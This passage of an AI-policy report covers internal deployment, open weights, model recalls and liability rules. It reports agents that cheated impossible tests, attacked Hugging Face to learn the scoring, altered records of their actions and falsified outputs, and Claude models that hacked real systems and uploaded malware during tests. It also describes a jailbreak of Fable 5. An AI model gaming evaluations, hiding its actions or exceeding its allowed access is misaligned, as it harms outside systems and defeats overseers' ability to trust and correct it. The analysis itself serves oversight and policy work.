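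Most of the trouble started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some also tried to alter records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified output, though only on a small scale.

A release rule would have missed most of this activity. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the models involved as an internal research prototype "never intended for public release", and deactivated it after the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation that OpenAI launched broadly that same week. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, a check on the version that customers received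 would have revealed little about agents running without its safeguards.

METR's investigation concentrated on one week and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR says the report notes any important redaction. Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, adds that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that week. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, a case discussed in a later chapter.

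### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

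In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the record to make this evidence clearer and reran the model from the same point, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model stopped once it identified its targets as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

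These incidents were much smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened. The company thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been properly isolated. That is probably true but only partly reassuring, because the mistake went unnoticed for months and the company's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

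The incidents also show that a developer can fail to notice serious problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. Even if a law had required prompt reporting, Anthropic could not have reported the fourth incident for seven months, because it did not know about it.

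Government testers face the same danger, as AISI's pause in August showed. AISI has reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, in addition to Anthropic's four.

### What the laws cover

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. They found three weaknesses in all four. The laws often leave it unclear whether they cover internal use. They require assessments at particular moments, while internal models change continuously. Officials also have little way of knowing which internal models exist.

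| Law or bill | Coverage of internal use | When a new assessment is due | What officials learn about a model that stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear, with an exemption for research and testing before a model is on the market | When the developer believes a change has materially undermined its earlier one | A general description of safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents |
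| California's SB 53 | Explicit for large developers, but with no definition of "extensive" use | Every quarter in summary, and after changes the developer considers substantial | Confidential summaries and incident reports, without the test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must take part in testing, but the ban applies only to release | No trigger for gradual changes | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

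The EU's rules are the most confusing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under Recital 97, which helps courts interpret the Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model its developer uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's next product might well be essential to it, but no court has ruled on this.

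The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further and calls for assessments of serious risks throughout a model's life. However, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer places it on the market.

California and New York come closest to covering internal use. Both states require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines "extensively", so it could refer to the number of users, the amount of computation or how much the company relies on the model's work. California's reports are covered in the chapter on developers' duties.

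Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more than it could when it was assessed. If the company treats each change as minor, it may never have to disclose any of them separately, and its next quarterly summary need not include the test results the summary is based on.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give officials the deepest access, but only on request. Kwon and Casper argue that the bill could not be enforced against a model that never leaves the company, because its main sanction is a ban on release. This seems slightly overstated, since a developer that refused a request would also face daily fines. They argue more convincingly that officials cannot request access to a model they don't know exists. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but it does not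 list their internal models.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues concluded from a review of more than 20 US and EU laws and proposals that in most cases a court could read "deploy" to include internal use. Legislators have since made that reading harder. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deploying as requiring access by a third party, and they cover internal use in separate, lighter provisions. A broad reading may still work for older or vaguer texts, but it is a weak basis for regulating companies that can afford good lawyers to contest it.

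Even a law that clearly covered internal use might not have covered the 2026 break-ins, which happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models rather than using them for real work. The EU exempts much of this testing, and it is doubtful whether a test would count as "extensive" use in California. Yet a hacking test is one of the riskiest things a developer does with a model, because the developer removes the safeguards and tells the model to attack something.

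### The argument over keeping models internal

By late 2026, some employees of the leading companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use permanently, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control in internal tests.

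OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The year's incidents support this. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it doesn't prevent theft or control what the model does on the company's own computers. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

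Holding models back could also create new risks. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models would concentrate power and leave society less time to understand what AI can do. The same delay creates a larger gap when progress is faster. If a measure of capability doubles every eight months, a four-month lead makes an internal model about 1.4 times as capable as the public one, compared with four times as capable if the measure doubles every two months.

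A strict release rule could encourage developers to keep more models internal, where the rule doesn't apply. Every test, report or delay required only for release makes internal use more attractive by comparison. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading companies to lose interest in releasing their best models even without such a rule, because preparing a product takes effort that could go into building the next model.

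Amodei has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would add a requirement that the model be available to the public for at least 90 days before it is used this way. The public version could have extra safeguards, so Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for AI research once Fable 5 had been out for 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to be used to build its successor.

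This argument is persuasive about models that are hard to control, but less so about knowledge that criminals could misuse. A model might behave well for the company's researchers and still be unsafe to offer to millions of strangers, a few of whom would try to get help with a weapon. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch such people is also too weak to supervise AI research. But the two kinds of monitoring serve different purposes, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other. His proposal would probably work best with exceptions for models whose main danger is misuse.

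### Possible remedies

Legislators could attach duties to training instead of release. A developer whose training run passed a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would then have to protect the weights and contain the model, whatever its plans for the model. This is the best way to address theft, because the weights need protection as soon as they exist. It also avoids disputes about what counts as deployment. CFG would go further and have governments decide before development which systems are too dangerous to build. Officials would then have to predict a model's dangers before anyone had trained it, which even its developer can seldom do.

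A compute threshold would still miss capable small models, such as o1-mini, and cover some large harmless ones. This matters less if the duties cost little. A company that has to protect the weights of a harmless model wastes some money, but it could lose the model's entire value if it were forbidden to use it.

Duties could also depend on what a model does inside the company. Kwon and Casper suggest they could apply when a model has access to sensitive systems, runs with reduced safeguards or does work the company relies on. Unlike a rule about "use", these criteria would cover hacking tests. But officials would depend on the company to tell them when a model met the criteria.

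A limit on the total computation a model uses after training would be easier to check. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and the model needs 10¹² operations for each token (a word or part of a word). The company could process a trillion tokens before its duties began. If staff ran 5,000 agents that each processed 10 million tokens a day, they would reach the limit in 20 days. At OpenAI, only about three days passed between the first post on the agents' main message board and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, so duties triggered by such a limit might well have begun too late. Such a limit would better suit gradual risks, such as growing reliance on a model for research.

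Once duties apply, they need to include more than paperwork. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch proposes outside auditors for all internal deployments and compulsory logging for untested models. Given what OpenAI's agents attempted, the logs would have to be stored where the models could not alter them. Auditors would also need the skill to interpret very large records. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand long transcripts, and they admit the AI was often unreliable.

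Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in other dangerous industries, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where oversight begins during research. They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict which employees can use the most advanced models and set up an internal board to oversee such decisions. They also recommend that companies share a document on each model's capabilities and safety measures with selected government agencies before internal use.

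Officials would at least learn from reports of this kind that a model exists, but the reports are weaker as a safety measure. A report on Mythos 5 before its hacking tests would probably have been reassuring, since Anthropic's audits had found nothing comparable. For the incidents of 2026, the most useful rule would have been a requirement to isolate any model undergoing hacking tests and to have someone independent check the isolation. This would have been less demanding than a licence and would not have delayed any release by much.

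### From internal use to download

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range from fully closed models to fully open ones, with gradual release, hosted access and downloads in between. The developer loses some control at each step toward openness, but can reverse every step except publishing the weights.

| Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
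|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Anthropic's Model 2 | Change it, restrict it or delete it |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos 5 | Choose the users, monitor them and end their access |
| The public, through a hosted service | Claude Fable 5 | Block requests, close accounts or switch it off |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Publish a newer version |

A developer can widen access to a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published four successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, watching for misuse before each release. A company could similarly host a model for several months before publishing the weights, and find many faults while it could still fix them. Some faults would still emerge only after publication, because people who have the weights can change the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow.

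Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because a copy works without any contact with the developer. A company that discovers a serious fault can remove the files from its website and publish a corrected version, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it. In the earlier worked example, testing before release was worthwhile because a dangerous model could not be withdrawn.

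Safeguards are also much weaker in an open model. CFG cites research in which a small number of training examples removed a model's refusals, for as little as $200. Some protections are harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, and the model then withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, which draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

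Rules on use have limited effect on open-weight models. A hospital or bank that runs one will follow the law because regulators can inspect it and it has a reputation to lose, but a criminal gang will not, and no intermediary can notice suspicious requests or close the gang's account. Police can prosecute the gang after an attack if they can find it. The lack of an intermediary hardly matters for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool, because the people responsible are mostly identifiable businesses.

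### The White House exemption

The Trump administration decided to exempt open models from its voluntary testing scheme. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, learned this in August from three people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the exemption is for models made by American companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media, says open models could face review later if their capabilities make a leap.

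The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. This makes more sense than exempting all open models. If American officials wait until an open model has made a leap in capability, people may already have downloaded it, so a review would have to take place before publication to prevent any harm.

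The best argument for the exemption is that open models may add little danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. It found that the research available then was too weak to establish the size of that risk for most kinds of misuse.

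In an invented example, an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 5% with the best open model and 6% with a new one. The marginal risk of publishing the new model is one percentage point, not the four-point increase over having no AI. If developers then publish four more models that each add a point, the rate reaches 10%, though no single release looked important. Marginal risk is therefore a good way to judge a single release but works poorly for a long series.

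Open models also have benefits. Researchers can study and modify them freely, and businesses can use them without depending on a few large suppliers. Hugging Face's security team was already using open-source models to investigate the break-in there when OpenAI made contact. Restrictions could also protect the leading closed developers from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models. Their claims may still be right, but their self-interest is a reason to check them carefully.

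AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking. If that lag still holds, an open model matching April's Claude Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November, and one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would be due between March and June 2027. The lag could change, but the estimate suggests that regulators will need to frequently review any exemption based on open models being less capable.

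A capability test before publication would be a better policy than a general exemption or a ban. It could cover only models that approached the ability of the best closed ones in hacking or biology, and a developer whose model failed could still offer it as a hosted service. But the strongest open models are currently Chinese. An American rule would not stop their developers from publishing, and it might drive American users towards their products. For now, exempting American open models probably adds little danger, because people who want to misuse an open model can download a better Chinese one.

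## Suspending or recalling a model after release

A company can shut down a model for every customer within hours if it hosts the model itself and has not published the weights. Anthropic did so in June 2026, three days after launching its most capable models, following an order from the US government. No law had been written for such a case, so the government used export controls. Members of Congress have since proposed several powers designed for this purpose.

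### What a recall needs

A recall starts with a sign of danger, such as a researcher's finding, an auditor's warning or an incident report from the developer. Officials then need the legal power to act and a standard for how much evidence is enough. The developer needs the technical means to carry out the order, and doing so can be difficult if the order covers only some users. It also needs to know how to challenge the order and what it must do to restore the model.

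How much evidence officials should need depends on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier worked example, a safe model produced 10 units of benefit a month and a dangerous one lost 100. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, suspending it for a month is worthwhile when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 10

or when p is above about 9%. If the suspension would prevent a single loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which would be far too strict here. Officials should therefore be able to act on fairly weak evidence, provided that the order expires soon unless they find something stronger.

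### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. By the end of that week, Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble that ended on Friday, 12 June, with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees.

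The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not formally restrict. It left its older models running. A developer that already verified its users' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

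According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government before the redeployment and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before.

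Anthropic also promised officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would tell them about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented these promises as an expansion of existing cooperation rather than conditions for lifting the controls. But it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

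Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His use of the word "approve" supports the critics who saw the process as effectively a licensing system.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could misuse the models by getting past their safeguards. It has not published the letter or its evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

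Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that its safeguards otherwise blocked as a precaution.

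Anthropic argued that officials should not recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a finding like this. It said that such a standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If the standard was that any jailbreak justifies a recall, Anthropic is right, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak and AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. But nobody outside the government knows what standard Lutnick applied. Officials may have feared that a method that worked for minor flaws would also work for serious ones, and they could not easily have ruled that out after three days of public use.

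Later events mostly support Anthropic. The department lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique. That fix would hardly have been enough if the department had thought the safeguards were weak in general. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI's own account would be more persuasive, particularly because CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

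The dispute was hard to settle partly because, as Anthropic notes, the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator could adopt a scale like this, but it would need to assign the scores itself, because a developer whose model could be suspended or recalled has an incentive to choose low ones.

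### The legal basis and the cost to customers

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but it had never before sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

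It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to an American server. Export rules do treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a user who receives an answer from Fable 5 has not received the model.

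Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under every statute it might rely on. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The case would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies. LawAI, a legal research group, takes no position on whether the suspension was wise, but it says that using improvised and legally doubtful powers, without due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix.

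The secrecy also made people more suspicious of the government's motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser does not claim the June order was retaliation, and the case for a proper procedure doesn't depend on whether it was. But an administration that had to publish its reasons could more easily answer an accusation of retaliation.

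Customers had no warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that Vercel, which resells access to AI models through its web-hosting service, told users it didn't know whether or when Fable 5 would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that if officials restrict a model again, companies may have to control every internal tool and automated agent that sends data to it, and check which employees are foreign. For two weeks, Mythos 5's users also lost a tool they had been using to find and repair flaws in their own software, which weakened some of the defences the order was meant to protect.

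The damage was probably modest, because both models were only three days old and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model.

### Measures short of withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, drew on cybersecurity incident response to describe what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can limit how often people use the model, which slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts. It can also filter certain outputs, forbid high-stakes uses or remove a feature such as internet access. As a last resort, it can shut the model down.

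Partial measures make full suspension harder to justify. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm a month and a filter would prevent 90 of them. If the model is safe, the filter reduces users' benefit by 1 unit a month, while suspension reduces it by 10. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the filter is worthwhile when p × 90 > (1 − p) × 1, or when p is above about 1%. Moving from the filter to full suspension prevents only 10 more units of harm if the model is dangerous and loses 9 more units of benefit if it is safe, so it is worthwhile only when p × 10 > (1 − p) × 9, or when p is above about 47%.

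This depends on the filter working, and a new filter might have undiscovered weaknesses. But the eventual solution in June was a filter. A cruder version that temporarily blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests might have been ready within days, and Fable 5's many other users could have kept using it as normal. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that the government had no option between "do nothing" and a worldwide shutdown.

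O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a team to plan for suspending or recalling a model, and reserve the right in customer contracts to restrict it. They also want a common approach across the industry, since a company that acts alone may lose customers to its rivals.

### Powers written for the purpose

None of the American proposals in the table is law. The European power is already in force.

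| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Limits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Probably a finding of possible weapons-related use | Commerce secretary | None made public | Very limited |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days | Departmental hearing; court review after a final order |
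| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | Proportionate action, with no expiry date | Reconsideration within five days of a petition; federal appeals court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | "Targeted", without details | "Due process", without details |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" action | European Commission | No expiry date | Right to be heard; EU courts |

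Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, has the most detailed provisions for suspending a model. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use, but only if there were a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An order could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, and could allow the model to run with specified safeguards. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

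The secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided the danger was too imminent. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

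These safeguards would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June, though not a quick court review. The company could have asked the secretary to lift the order and received an answer within 14 days. It could also have asked for a hearing, where the department would have had to show "adequate evidence", but the department could have taken 30 days to decide. The secretary could have chosen the hearing officer. No court could have reviewed a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If a provisional order lapsed, it seems no court would ever decide whether it had been lawful. Forty-five days is a long time in an industry where OpenAI launched two generations of models eight weeks apart.

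It is unclear whether section 8 would have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak. For cyber weapons, the bill counts only help that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic found that other public models gave the same help. But a separate exclusion covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model". The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from excusing one dangerous model by pointing to another. The department and a developer could read these clauses in opposite ways.

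Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, as the sponsors' summary stresses (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The government therefore could not use export law as a shortcut when acting on such a risk. But an administration that said it wanted to keep a useful technology from foreign rivals could probably still send a letter like Lutnick's.

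The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large providers to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and suspend individual accounts. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and companies that earned at least $500 million from those models in the previous year. After a covered incident, the homeland security secretary could order a provider to take proportionate action. Defying an order could cost the provider $20 million a day.

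Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system and loss of control. Unintended conduct by a model also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and if the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, much earlier than section 8 would allow. But the order would have no expiry date, so a company that lost its appeal would have no fixed date for a new decision.

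*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text might cover neither case. It excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". Fable 5 had not done any of the things the bill lists, and the concern was instead about what people might do with it.

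The SAFE AI Act is less developed. Its sponsors were still taking advice on the text when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it on 19 November. A day earlier, California had published recommendations that included giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both for not specifying what evidence would count as an emergency. Section 8 largely has the same gap, since it defines "imminent" only as "present or impending".

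Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models apply from 2 August 2026, so it could not use them in the June case.

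The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any promises from it binding. It can require measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal, although a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, and the procedure suits a persistent fault better than an emergency.

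Section 8 has the best protection against an order that lasts too long, and the Kill Switch Act provides the fastest access to a judge. A good statute would combine these strengths. It would set a low standard of proof for a short, narrow order and require a court hearing within days if an order removed a model from the market entirely. It would also need to cover dangerous misuse before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act does not clearly do.

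### When a recall comes too late

In June the government acted about a day after the Amazon finding reached the Treasury, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. It would be hard to move much faster. Even so, a recall cannot erase answers that users have already saved. Anyone who had discovered the technique before Amazon could have kept a list of software flaws and used it after the model went offline.

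Suspending a model works better against an agent that is still running. A hosted agent needs the developer's servers for every step, so switching off the model stops it wherever it is acting. But software that the agent has already installed elsewhere can keep running. For example, the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded during a test could have kept running on 15 systems. If an agent managed to copy its own weights to another computer, the developer would have no control over that copy.

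In practice, none of these powers reach weights that people have already downloaded. A section 8 order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, which would not normally include a stranger who had downloaded the model months earlier. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a model as a service, so it could cover a large cloud company that hosted an open model but not a developer that only published one. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because most of these restrictions would be unenforceable. Removing the files from popular websites would still make a model harder to find, which might deter casual misuse.

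A recall also becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on a model. Fable 5 had hardly been out long enough for businesses to rely on it. If a model had spent a year scheduling hospital staff or answering emergency calls, shutting it down could cause deaths, and officials might hesitate even with good evidence of danger. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary, when writing rules on shutdown, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Moving customers is only safe if the replacement can do the work and someone has practised the change.

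The June suspension may also have made future recalls less effective, because a business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to run its next system on downloaded weights.

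## Rules on use, liability for harm and incident reports

Governments cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but they can still set rules for how banks decide on loans, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and require developers to report accidents. These powers apply when someone uses a model or after something has gone wrong. Many lawyers and computer scientists think regulators should rely mainly on rules on use.

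### The case for regulating use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that the text of a phishing email can look ordinary, such as a reminder that a deadline is near and a request to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that most defences belong where attacks arrive, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

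Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for misuse such as phishing, because a phishing email looks like any other email. It fits less well with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. The events of 2026 support a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some precautions work best in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

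*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal argument for rules on use. The uses of a general-purpose model raise very different problems, such as unfair screening of tenants and security flaws in computer code. A rule about the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Regulators have to base it on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often bear little relation to harm.

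Rules on use also give inspectors something definite to measure. The maker of a hiring tool can set aside data on past applicants whose results it knows, run the tool on them, and count the errors. Another tester with the same data should get the same answer. American agencies have long treated a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.7, and the employer has to explain the difference. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a general-purpose model, because it has no single task and its behavior depends on how each customer adapts it.

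Much of the necessary law already exists. American lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, a 1996 health-privacy law that now protects patient data in AI tools. Health and banking regulators also already know their industries, which a new AI agency would have to learn. A student who uses a model to summarise lecture notes needs no supervision, even if a hospital uses the same model to sort patients.

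Rules tied to a technology also encourage companies to design around them. Wang and colleagues describe how EU law on genetically modified crops covered recombinant DNA, so seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those made with recombinant DNA. AI developers could respond to a compute threshold by training models just below it. A rule against discriminatory hiring is harder to avoid this way because it applies to any tool the employer chooses.

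### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. It bans a few uses and imposes many duties on "high-risk" ones. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by Annex I and needs an outside check, such as a lift or medical device. It also counts if Annex III lists its purpose, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, border control or policing. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents, but must write down its reasons before selling the system.

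A software company that rents a general-purpose model and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants is the tool's provider under the Act. It has to assess and reduce the tool's risks, check the data for bias, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. It then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for most Annex III uses, while outside bodies mainly check products and some biometric systems. The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it has to keep monitoring how the tool performs.

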